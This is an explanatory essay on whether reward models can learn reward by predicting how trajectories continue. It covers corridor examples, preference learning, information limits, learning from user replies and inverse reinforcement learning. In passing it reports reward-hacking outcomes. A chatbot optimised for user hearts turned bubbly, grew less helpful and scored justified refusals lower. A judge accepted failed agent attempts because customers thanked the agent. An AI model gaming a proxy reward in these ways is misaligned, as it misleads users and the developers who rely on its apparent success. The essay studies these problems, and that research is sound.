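# Training reward models to predict how a trajectory continues: why it can work and when it cannot

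## Trajectories, rewards and what it means to predict a continuation

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a piece of behaviour, such as a few seconds of a robot's movement or an answer to a question, and outputs a single number estimating how good that behaviour is. Developers use this score to train other AI systems to produce high-scoring behaviour more often. They also use it to choose among several answers from a system, keeping the one with the highest score.

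Most developers fit the network to human judgements. A cheaper source of data is raw recordings of behaviour, such as web text, game logs or videos of people at work. Nobody has marked these recordings as good or bad, but each one shows what happened next, so a reward model can be trained to predict how a recording continues. Whether this teaches the network anything about reward depends on who produced the recording and why, and on what exactly "predict" means. Explaining this precisely requires some vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward.

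### A corridor with a reward at one end

A corridor has five cells in a row, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. A walker starts in cell 3 and moves one cell left or right at each step, stopping at cell 1 or cell 5. One of these two ends gives a reward of 1, and every other cell gives nothing. An observer does not know which end has the reward and, before seeing the walker move, considers both equally likely.

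The corridor resembles an older random walk described in the notes *Applying LSTD on Example 6.2 of Sutton and Barto (1998)*. Both walks start in the centre and go left or right with equal probability. In the older one the reward of +1 is always at the right end, whereas in the corridor its location has to be found out.

The usual definitions come from *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's (2018) textbook on reinforcement learning. A *state* is the situation at one moment, described fully enough that nothing earlier matters for what comes next. In the corridor, it is the number of the cell. An *action* is the walker's choice to go left or right. A *policy* is the rule for choosing, and it gives each action a probability in each state. Tossing a coin at every step is a policy, and so is always going right. Everything outside the walker's choice is the *environment*,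 which determines the state that follows a given state and action. In the corridor, a step right from cell 3 always leads to cell 4. On a slippery floor the same step might sometimes fail, so the environment would give each possible next state a probability.

The *reward function* assigns a number to each step or outcome, and the *return* is the sum of those numbers from some moment onwards. The sum is often discounted, meaning that each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The *value* of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy.

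Suppose the reward is at the right end, there is no discounting, and the walker tosses a coin to choose each step. Each inner cell has a value halfway between those of its two neighbours, counting the left end as 0 and the right end as 1, so cells 2, 3 and 4 have values 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. For a walker who always goes right, all three cells have value 1, because a value depends on the policy as well as the reward. The *advantage* of an action is how much its expected return exceeds the policy's average from that state. When the coin-tosser in cell 3 steps right, the expected return rises from 1/2 to 3/4, so the advantage of that step is 1/4.

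A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions, for example 3, right, 4, left, 3, right, 4, right, 5. Any consecutive stretch of it is a *segment*. If we cut the trajectory at some point, the part before the cut is the *prefix* and the part after it is the *continuation*. Sutton and Barto also include the reward at each step. Most raw recordings lack rewards. A log of the walk, for example, contains only cells and steps, so the observer has to guess what reward, if any, the walker received at the end.

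### How text fits

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) describes this process as a trajectory. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. The environment only adds that token to the end of the text to form the next state. The episode stops when the model produces a special end token. In the paper's formulation, the model receives the whole reward at that last step and zero before it.

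The language model is the policy, and the probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. Generating a response is slow because the model produces the tokens one at a time. Calculating the probability of an existing response takes one pass through the network, as Han and Hu point out, so it is practical to score large amounts of existing text.

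*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) uses a coarser division that treats the whole response as a single action, as developers usually do when training from human preferences. The prompt comes from a dataset, the model answers once, and one score covers the entire answer. This division has no steps within an answer, so anything that scores an unfinished answer needs the token-by-token version.

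Web text fits the same scheme, except that the policy is the writer's. A network that predicts web text well has approximated a blend of the policies of many writers with varied aims.

### Learning a reward from human comparisons

For many tasks, nobody can write down the reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula tends to reward behaviour that satisfies it but isn't what anyone wanted. Christiano, Leike and colleagues instead showed people two segments, as video clips of one to two seconds, and asked which was better. People could also call the clips equal or decline to compare them.

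To turn these choices into a reward function, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for estimating scores from pairwise contests. The network $\hat r$ assigns a reward to every step, and the score $\hat R(\sigma)$ of a segment $\sigma$ is the sum over its steps. The predicted probability that a person prefers segment 1 to segment 2 is

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)} + e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(\sigma^1) - \hat R(\sigma^2))}}.$$

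Equal scores give each clip a 50% probability of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring clip about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it about 88%. Training adjusts the network to minimise the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. If the network gave one clip 88%, the penalty is about 0.13 if the person chose that clip and about 2.1 if they chose the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accurately describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

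The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. As Lambert notes, adding the same constant to both doesn't change any predicted preference, so a score of 3 is meaningful only in comparison with another score. The method is the same for language models, except that it compares two answers to one prompt instead of two trajectory segments. The network is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Robotics researchers still use the version with segments, and *PrefMoE* (2026) states the same formula and loss.

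With 700 human comparisons, Christiano and colleagues nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons per game, the results ranged from better than ordinary training to a failure to get past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. The largest of these experiments took only about five hours of a person's time.

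### Why look for another source

Lambert estimates that collecting good labels for a modern language model costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions, and gives about $500,000 as the size of a smaller contract. Buyers can expect to discard much of the early batches. The labels also become less useful when a new family of models arrives, because the new models write differently and the most useful comparisons are between answers from the current family.

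Human judgments are also noisy. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the better clip, which caps the predicted probability at 95%. For text, inattention doesn't explain all the disagreement. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, examined MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the pairs. On the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other, which are presumably the easier ones, the two groups still chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

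Much of this disagreement disappears in averages. Ranking the six models in the dataset by expert labels or by crowd labels gave the same order. But a reward model trains on the individual labels, and Jha conjectures, without having tested it, that the disagreement carries over into the trained network. Some errors are also systematic, so more data will not average them out. Lambert lists a preference for long answers and for flattery among the known biases of human labels.

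Another AI system could do the labelling cheaply. *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimated that having a GPT-4-class model judge ten public preference datasets, roughly 849,000 pairs in all, would cost just under $2,000. That weakens the argument from cost for anyone willing to accept machine judgements, but AI labelling does less to reduce noise. The three AI judges that Jha tested reversed their verdict on between 24% and 45% of pairs when the two answers swapped places, and all three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts. The better argument for raw recordings is that they involve no judge whose quirks the reward model could pick up. But without a judge, any information about the reward has to come from the recorded behaviour itself.

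### The probability of a continuation

How could it get there? The probability of a trajectory, in the form Lambert gives, is the probability of the starting state, times the probability of every action under the policy, times the probability of every move the environment makes in response. For a continuation that starts from a state $s_t$ and runs to the end at time $T$, only the later factors remain:

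$$P(\text{continuation} \mid s_t) = \prod_{k=t}^{T-1} \underbrace{\pi(a_k \mid s_k)}_{\text{policy}} \; \underbrace{p(s_{k+1} \mid s_k, a_k)}_{\text{environment}}.$$

The reward function does not appear in the formula for a continuation's probability. For example, the coin-tossing walker in cell 3 goes straight to the right end with probability 1/2 × 1 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/4, where the halves come from the coin and the ones from the corridor. This probability is the same whichever end gives the reward.

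The reward is absent from the formula partly because the record omits it. Sutton and Barto's environment function gives the joint probability of the next state *and* the next reward. If the log of the walk had included the payments, the product would include these joint probabilities, and a single visit to either end would settle the question. Summing over the possible rewards removes them and leaves the formula above. In intermediate cases, the record contains no explicit reward but does contain something that depends on it, such as a user's thanks or complaint after an answer.

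Without such feedback, the reward can affect the continuation only through the policy terms. A walker who knows where the reward is and wants it will tend to head that way, so the values of $\pi$ differ between the corridor with the reward on the left and the one with the reward on the right. If whoever chose the policy ignored the reward, the values are the same in both corridors, and the continuation provably carries no information about the reward. In text, the environment terms all equal 1, so the product depends only on the writer's choices of words.

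### Five uses of continuation prediction

"Training a reward model to predict the continuation" can refer to several procedures, which differ in how they use the prediction and in what the network learns.

- A researcher can treat the reward as a hidden cause of the behaviour and look for the reward function that best explains the recorded continuations, which is the problem of inverse reinforcement learning.
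- The likelihood of a continuation under a trained predictor can itself serve as the reward, so that behaviour scores well when it resembles the recordings.
- A network can learn to give the true continuation a higher score than decoys, as Fan and colleagues did with web text, using the Bradley–Terry loss with "came next" in the place of "preferred".
- A score can estimate how the continuation will turn out, for instance the probability, at each token of a solution to a mathematics problem, that the final answer will be correct.
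- Prediction can be an extra task, which the network practises alongside its scoring in the hope that the features it develops for the one will help with the other.

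## When a continuation carries information about the reward

Before choosing among these uses, a developer needs to know whether the recordings contain any information about the reward at all. The coin-tossing walker's recordings contain none, for three reasons:

1. The environment's transitions do not depend on the reward. A step right from cell 3 leads to cell 4, wherever the reward is.
2. The record contains no sign of the reward, such as a payment, a score or somebody's reaction.
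3. The policy is independent of the reward. The walker's choices would be the same if the reward were at the other end.

When all three premises hold, the continuation is independent of the reward, so no learning method can extract information about the reward from it, even with more recordings or a larger network.

### Why the premises are enough

Let $\theta$ stand for the unknown reward function. In general, both the policy's factors and the environment's factors in a continuation's probability could depend on $\theta$. The first premise removes $\theta$ from the environment's factors, and the third removes it from the policy's. The second ensures that nothing else in the record could depend on $\theta$. The continuation's probability is therefore the same for every $\theta$. This also holds if the observer doesn't know the policy. The observer then averages the product over all the policies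 the walker might have, and independence means that each policy's weight is the same for every $\theta$.

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each reward function by the probability of the data under it, then rescales. If the recordings are equally probable under every reward function, that factor cancels and the observer's beliefs don't change. Training a network to find the reward function that makes the recordings most likely doesn't help either. The gradient of the likelihood is zero everywhere, so the network's final output reflects its random starting weights or any preference for simple rewards that the designer built in.

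Information theory puts a number on this. The *mutual information* between the reward and a continuation $C$ is the average reduction in uncertainty about the reward from seeing the continuation:

$$I(\theta; C) = H(\theta) - H(\theta \mid C).$$

Here $H$ measures uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities, such as the two ends of the corridor. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) uses the mutual information between the reward and the *policy* as an upper bound on how much any inference procedure can improve on the prior, on average. The improvement is the decrease in the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true reward. If the policy is independent of the reward, the bound is zero. A bigger network or a better loss function cannot add information that the recordings lack.

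*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to make this point without a prior over rewards. It treats a data source as a function from reward functions to data, possibly an unlimited amount. If the source returns the same data for two reward functions, nothing computed from that data can distinguish them. When the data comes from a policy that ignores the reward, the function is constant, so the data cannot distinguish any reward function from any other.

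A network can still learn a lot about corridors, or about English, from such recordings, but that doesn't show that what it learns will make it a better reward model once labels are available.

### The corridor by Bayes' rule

Now suppose the walker knows where the reward is and, at each step, moves toward it with probability $e^b/(1+e^b)$. This is a simple *noisily rational* policy, meaning one that takes better actions more often. The parameter $b$ sets how reliably it does so, and at $b=0$ the walker chooses its direction at random.

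At $b=1$ the walker steps towards the reward 73% of the time. The observer starts at 50% for each end and sees a step right. That step had probability 0.73 if the reward is on the right and 0.27 if it is on the left, so Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{right end} \mid \text{step right}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.73}{0.5 \times 0.73 + 0.5 \times 0.27} = 0.73.$$

A second step right takes the walker to cell 5 and raises the observer's confidence to 88%. If the walker had instead gone right, left, right, right, the extra left and right steps would have cancelled exactly and the observer would still have finished at 88%, so a longer continuation isn't necessarily more informative.

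If a walker heads for the reward with probability $p$, the average information in its first step is 1 bit minus the remaining uncertainty of $-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits.

| $b$ | Chance of stepping towards the reward | Bits from the first step | Bits from a whole walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.47 | 0.87 |

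A scripted walker who always goes left also gives 0 bits. A left step has probability 1 whether the reward is on the left or the right, so the observer stays at 50%. A network could predict this walker's next step perfectly but could never beat 50% on the coin-tosser's, even though neither walker's steps carry any information about the reward. High accuracy at predicting continuations is therefore no evidence that a network has learned about reward.

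The scripted walker misleads an observer who mistakes it for a noisily rational one with $b=1$. After a single walk, this observer assigns an 88% probability to the reward being at the left end. The reward is on the right half the time, so the observer's average loss is about 1.6 bits, compared with 1 bit for someone who has seen no walks. After ten walks, the observer's odds in favour of the left end are roughly 485 million to one, and the reward is still on the right half the time.

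Chan and colleagues found the same danger in simulations. They gave simulated people biases such as short-sightedness and optimism, then inferred their rewards on the usual assumption that people are noisily rational. The inferred rewards were sometimes worse than the prior. Assuming the right kind of bias, even to the wrong degree, often worked much better.

An observer cannot tell from the walk alone whether the always-left walker wants something at the left end or is indifferent to where it goes. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that any behaviour is optimal for an agent whose reward is the same everywhere, so an observer can never rule out such a reward, even after watching the agent in many environments. To know which is true of the walker, the observer needs to find out how the policy was chosen.

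### Three meanings of "fixed policy"

Whether a fixed policy carries information about the reward depends on what "fixed" means.

It is true of a policy that somebody chose without regard to the reward, such as "always left" or "toss a coin".

"Fixed" can also mean that the learner already knows the policy. Suppose the observer has read the walker's instructions, which are to go right 73% of the time. Watching the walk then adds no information about the reward, because the reward affects the walk only through those instructions. But if the observer knows that whoever wrote the instructions wanted the walker to reach the reward, the observer can already infer from them that the reward is more likely to be at the right end.

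The third possibility is a policy that stays the same throughout the recording but that somebody originally chose for the reward. Recordings of experts are usually like this. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, works with a log from a single expert whose policy never changes. The log gradually reveals the policy, and the policy is evidence about the reward. After $n$ recordings the observer has

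$$I(\theta; C_1,\dots,C_n) = I(\theta;\pi) - I(\theta;\pi \mid C_1,\dots,C_n).$$

The first term on the right is the ceiling. The second is how much more the observer would learn about the reward if told the policy. It shrinks as recordings accumulate, and once it reaches zero, further recordings add no information about the reward.

At $b=1$, the ceiling in the corridor is 1 bit. The first walk supplies 0.47 bits on average, and all later walks together supply the remaining 0.53. The ceiling is also 1 bit at $b=0.1$, because a walker who leans right by 2.5 percentage points still differs from one who leans left. But each step contains about a ninetieth as much information as at $b=1$, so the observer needs far more steps. Kang notes that if two reward functions lead to exactly the same policy, the logs have the same distribution and no estimator can tell the two functions apart. The next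 section discusses how precisely a reward can be identified when the policy does depend on it.

A walker's path can reveal nothing new about the reward even when the walker cares about it. Suppose the observer knows that the reward is on the right, but not whether it is worth 1 or 2. A perfectly rational walker goes right in both cases. A noisily rational walker, who chooses more reliably when the stakes are higher, might go right 73% of the time for the smaller reward and 88% for the larger, so its choices give evidence about the reward's size. Chan and colleagues prove that, in a family of problems with one state and two actions, perfectly rational choices carry no information about the reward, while noisily rational choices carry all of it.

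They also simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four candidate rewards and therefore 2 bits to learn. Converted to bits, the information that the driver's behavior revealed about the reward was about 1.0 when the driver planned three steps ahead, 0.8 for five steps, and less than 0.01 for seven. The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four rewards, while the other two drove off the road to overtake if the reward gave enough weight to speed.

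### Cases that test the premises

Sometimes the environment's transitions depend on the reward. If the coin-tossing walker bounces off the empty end and stops only at the reward, one complete walk gives the full bit of information about which end holds the reward, even though the policy is still random. Games that move the player to a new level for reaching the goal work this way.

A score on the screen has the same effect. If a counter goes from 0 to 1 when the walker reaches the right end, the record shows where the reward is, and a network that predicts the next frame has to learn which events raise the counter. This information about the reward comes from the counter rather than from the walker's choices.

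The observer also has to know what the sign means. Seeing a lamp light up at one end of the corridor gives the observer 1 bit of information about where the reward is if they know that the lamp marks the reward, but none if they think it equally likely that the lamp marks the empty end. This matters when the sign is something subtler than a score, such as a user's reply.

Selection can make recordings informative about the reward even when the policy that produced them is not. Suppose a collector who knows where the reward is keeps 90% of the coin-tosser's walks that end there and 30% of the others. Of the walks kept, 75% end at the reward, and each gives about 0.19 bits of information about its location. In general, selection multiplies the probability of each trajectory by its chance of being kept, and that chance depends on the reward. Text that an editor or a quality filter has screened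 is informative for this reason, even if its writers wrote at random. However, the learner picks up the collector's standard, which may not be the one the developer cares about.

A policy trained earlier on a related reward is informative about the new reward only as far as the two rewards agree. If the walker learned to go to one end because an old reward was there, and the new reward is at the same end in four cases out of five, the first walk gives 0.28 bits of information about the new reward. Later walks add nothing, because the observer already knows where this walker goes. Similarly, a modern chatbot's logs contain traces of the human preferences its developer trained it on, but somebody has already collected those preferences.

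A continuation can carry information about the reward even when the walker's path doesn't depend on the reward, because the reward may depend on the path. If crowds drift left for no particular reason and a shopkeeper opens a stall where the crowds are, their path is evidence of where the stall is. The continuation is uninformative only if neither the path nor the reward depends on the other.

### Learning from reactions in the record

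The clearest recent examples of using signs of the reward in the record are methods that train on what users say after an answer. The prefix is the conversation up to and including the answer, and the continuation is the user's response. That response carries information about the reward regardless of which policy produced the answer. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) extends the idea to agents by treating everything that follows an action as a training signal, including replies, tool outputs and changes in a terminal window.

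The simplest version predicts a user's reaction directly. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to estimate the probability that a user of Meta's chatbot would put a heart on a message. Only about 0.1% of messages received one, so they raised the share to 10% in a training set of a million examples. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts from live users. Training the chatbot with a substantial weight on this score, alongside helpfulness and safety, produced 28% more hearts in a live test.

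This model learned the reward in the record, which was hearts. Training the chatbot hard on that reward made its tone more bubbly, lowered its helpfulness scores and encouraged sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The model also gave lower scores to justified refusals, because people rarely put a heart on a refusal.

Written replies are more common than hearts, but most of them don't evaluate the response. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi et al., 2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. About 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. A manual check suggested that most of the neutral messages were new requests. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu et al., 2025) used a broader definition of feedback, which included messages that refined or clarified the original request. It found that about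 36% of follow-ups in WildChat contained feedback by this definition, and fewer than 2% were praise.

Peng and colleagues sorted follow-ups into levels of satisfaction, discarded the ambiguous ones and kept 186,000 examples. Their reward model sees the conversation and the answer but not the follow-up, and predicts which of four levels $y$ the user's reaction will reach. Its score is the expected level:

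$$R(x) = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{3} P(y > k \mid x).$$

The larger of two such models, with 8 billion parameters, scored 69.7% on the hardest pairs in RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model picks the correct answer despite misleading style. The best of eight reward models trained on ordinary preference pairs scored 62.8%. On another benchmark, RewardBench, the 8-billion-parameter model beat only one of those eight. For the same number of examples, training data from more users produced better models, as one would expect if individual users' quirks average out.

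Some quirks don't average out, because users share them. People complain when a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, even when the refusal is right. These complaints carry information about what users want, which is fewer refusals. Peng and colleagues found and corrected 572 of them, about 0.3% of the data. When they trained the smaller model without the corrections, its accuracy on pairs where the refusal was the better answer fell from 90% to 29%.

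A reward model isn't the only way to use a reply. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, show the language model the user's follow-up $o$ and ask how this changes the probability of each token $y_i$ in the answer it had already given to conversation $x$:

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}.$$

Training then makes tokens with a positive $A_i$ more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. When a user asked for a draft email in a more formal tone, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" received large negative values. When the user instead asked for the product of 27 and 4, all the values were close to zero.

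The independence argument explains that second result. By Bayes' rule, an ideal predictor's ratio for the whole answer $y$ equals $p(o \mid x, y)/p(o \mid x)$, the factor by which the answer changed the probability of the follow-up. If the user would have changed the subject after any answer, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0.

Complaints are harder to explain this way. Given that a complaint follows, an ideal predictor should assign the offending answer a higher probability, because offending answers cause complaints. The method assigns it a lower probability because the prompt instructs the model to use the future message as guidance, and the model can already infer from a complaint what the user wants.

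Kleine Buening and colleagues also derive a link between the signal and the user's hidden reward, under assumptions they call idealised, including ideal prediction. On average, the signal for a whole answer equals its reward minus a normalising term. That term also varies with the answer, so a larger signal need not mean a better answer, even under these assumptions. The experiments are better evidence for the method than the derivation.

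In those experiments they trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 14,000 conversations that an earlier project had selected from WildChat because they contained user feedback. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general chat quality, rose from 37.9% to 46.1%. Training the same model to imitate the chatbot's answers in that dataset lowered the rate to 18.9%. The two procedures differ in more than their data, but the contrast suggests that most of the useful information was in the users' messages. The chatbot's answers came from older models that Qwen3-4B had little to learn from. The larger Qwen3-8B gained 2.6 points from training on the selected conversations and 1.4 from training on a random sample of WildChat.

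Other results are mixed. Jin and colleagues had a model rewrite its mathematical solutions after simulated users told it which step was wrong. Training on the rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%, but the simulated users' feedback was unusually well informed because human annotators had already located the errors. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that using the content of real users' feedback helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

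Part of the difficulty is that one message can serve several purposes. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) splits each follow-up into corrections that any valid answer would have needed (such as fixing a factual error), optional refinements (such as a request for a kitchen analogy), and content that carries no information about the earlier answer (such as a request for an unrelated poem). The system makes corrections part of its default behaviour, applies refinements only where they seem to fit, and learns nothing from the rest.

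Even a model that reads replies perfectly is limited by what the user knows, because the outcome can affect the user's reaction only through what the user sees of it. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) had small language models work on simulated tasks by day and trained them each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. One judge was a separate model that read only the request and the user's reaction. In a customer-service test, the customers could see the conversation but not the database that showed whether the agent had done the job. The judge read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.

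Polite replies caused judging errors even when users knew the outcome. In a shopping test, an earlier version of the judge classified polite resignation as success, and three of five runs collapsed after the first night's training. Across 97 two-week shopping runs, those with a larger share of failures among the accepted attempts tended to end worse (rank correlation −0.81).

### What web text breaks

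Human-written web text mainly breaks the premise that the policy is independent of the reward. People write to explain, persuade, sell or amuse, and some of those aims overlap with what a developer wants from a good answer. Some of the text also contains reactions, such as a forum user replying that a fix worked. Editors and moderators also filter the text to some extent.

For a reward such as "this is a helpful and correct answer", the dependence is probably weak, because writers' aims vary. Suppose a tenth of the walkers in the corridor head for the reward with $b=2$ and the rest choose each step by a coin toss. The first step of a randomly picked walker then gives about 0.004 bits of information about where the reward is, compared with 0.47 bits for a walker known to be seeking it. If another tenth head away from the reward just as reliably, as writers who set out to mislead might, the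 first step gives no information.

The prefix can help by showing what kind of writer produced the text. If the opening lines identify a group in which half the walkers are seeking the reward and the rest toss coins, the same step gives about 0.11 bits, roughly 25 times as much as in the first crowd. The corridor's numbers are illustrative, not estimates for real text. But they suggest that a page's opening, which shows whether it is a textbook or an advertisement, could matter more than the number of pages.

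## Inferring the reward from behaviour that pursues it

Predicting continuations is best justified when the observer can assume that the agent is pursuing the reward, and the observer has a model of how the reward affects the agent's actions. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from these assumptions. It treats the reward as an unknown in that model and selects the candidate reward that gives the recorded continuation the highest probability.

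*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an early method, published by Ng and Russell in 2000, that looks for a reward under which the expert's policy beats every alternative by a margin. Most later work lets the expert choose worse actions some of the time.

### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

The most common model assumes that the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for the entropy of its choices, meaning how random they are. For a candidate reward $r_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$, three equations define the agent's policy:

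$$Q(s,a)=r_\theta(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')],\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)},\qquad \pi_\theta(a\mid s)=e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then continuing to act the same way, $s'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. $V$ is a softened maximum over actions. The best action contributes most, but every action contributes something, so the agent takes every action with some probability.

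Suppose the walker takes exactly two steps from cell 3, without discounting. Reaching the right end gives an unknown reward $\theta$, and finishing anywhere else gives 0. In cell 4, with one step left, going right is worth $\theta$ and going back is worth 0, so $V(4)=\log(e^\theta+1)$. In cell 2 both steps are worth 0, so $V(2)=\log 2$. The walker therefore goes right on the first step with probability $(e^\theta+1)/(e^\theta+3)$. If it does, it goes right again with probability $e^\theta/(e^\theta+1)$, so it reaches the right end with probability $e^\theta/(e^\theta+3)$.

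Listing the four possible walks gives the same answer. Each walk gets a weight of $e$ to the power of its total reward, so one walk weighs $e^\theta$ and the other three weigh 1. A walk's probability is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Many papers start from this trajectory form, which matches the step-by-step equations here because the corridor has no randomness or discounting. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that applying it to an agent who discounts tacitly assumes that the agent picks each action for its immediate reward.

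To fit $\theta$, the observer maximises the log-likelihood, which adds up $\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ over the recorded steps. Its gradient has a simple form:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\sum_t \gamma^t\,\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)}_{\text{observed}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\nabla_\theta r_\theta(S_t,A_t)\Big]}_{\text{predicted}}.$$

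(If the environment involves chance, the two sides are equal on average.) In the two-step corridor, the gradient per walk is the observed share of walks that reach the right end minus the predicted share. If half of the recorded walks reach it and the model predicts 25% at $\theta=0$, the gradient is 0.25 and the observer raises $\theta$. The prediction rises to 47.5% at $\theta=1$ and to 50% at $\theta=\log 3\approx1.10$, where the gradient is zero and the fitting stops. In larger problems, the predicted term takes more computation than the observed one because it requires solving a reinforcement learning problem for each new candidate reward.

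Economists have long used the same model under another description. Their agent always takes the best option, but each option carries a random payoff that the observer cannot see. Kang proves that, for one standard distribution of these payoffs, the two descriptions give exactly the same policy. An observer therefore cannot tell from recorded behaviour whether an unexpected step came from randomness in choosing or from a passing preference.

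### Learning before the trajectory ends

Sometimes the most useful time to infer a goal is before the agent reaches it. Liu and Zhu (2024), in *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, update the reward after every step of a single ongoing trajectory. Their loss at time $t$ is

$$L_t(\theta)=-\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)+\frac{\lambda\gamma^t}{2}\lVert\theta-\bar\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term is large when the model gave the latest action a low probability. The second term keeps the parameters near $\bar\theta$, a starting point learned from related tasks, because part of one trajectory provides very little data. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the second term.

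The gradient again compares observed with predicted behaviour, except that the current policy fills in the part of the observed trajectory that has not happened yet. In the two-step corridor at $\theta=0$, suppose the observer has seen only a step from cell 3 to cell 4. The current policy reaches the right end half the time from cell 4 and a quarter of the time from cell 3. The difference of 0.25 raises $\theta$, even though the observer has not seen the walker reach the right end. Comparing only the first steps would leave $\theta$ unchanged, because neither the observed nor the predicted first step reaches the right end.

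Liu and Zhu tested this on simulated robots that had to hold a target speed. For one of them, HalfCheetah, the learned policy performed about as well as the demonstrator after 400 of 1,000 steps. Without the starting point from related tasks, it needed more than 900, and the naive method fell well short even after all 1,000. In another simulation, a gunman walked 140 steps from a door to a target. The learned reward did not reveal the target after 40 steps, roughly located it after 60 and pinpointed it after 80.

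These demonstrators were artificial, and the robots' starting point came from 50 tasks that differed only in target speed, so the results provide little evidence of how quickly the method would infer a person's reward. The robot experiments also scored the learned policy by how well it performed, but a policy can match the demonstrator exactly even when the reward behind it is wrong.

### What perfect prediction leaves open

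Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, with 0 for states where the trajectory ends. *Potential shaping* changes the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Suppose the right end of the corridor gives a reward of 1, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and $\Phi$ is 2 in cell 4 and 0 everywhere else.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 | 0 | 1.8 |
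| 4 to 5 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 to 3 | 0 | −2 |
| Any other | 0 | 0 |

The direct walk to the right end has a return of 0.9 under both the original and the shaped reward, since 1.8 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, even though the shaped reward appears to describe a walker who likes cell 4 and dislikes the right end. A detour from cell 3 to cell 4 and back adds nothing under either reward. In general, shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same $\Phi(s)$. The policy depends only on differences between these values, so it stays the same, and the two rewards predict every continuation equally well.

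Skalse and colleagues showed that, given unlimited data, the trajectories of a noisily rational agent determine its reward up to exactly three kinds of change: potential shaping, moving reward between the possible outcomes of a single action while keeping its average the same, and changing the reward for transitions that the agent can never reach. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for much more general spaces of states and actions.

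Trajectories of a perfectly rational agent determine less about the reward, because they show which actions are best in the states it visits but not by how much. A perfectly rational walker goes straight from cell 3 to cell 5 and never enters cell 2. Its trajectories would be the same whether the reward at the left end were 0 or 0.99. That reward cannot be 2, because the walker would then have gone left.

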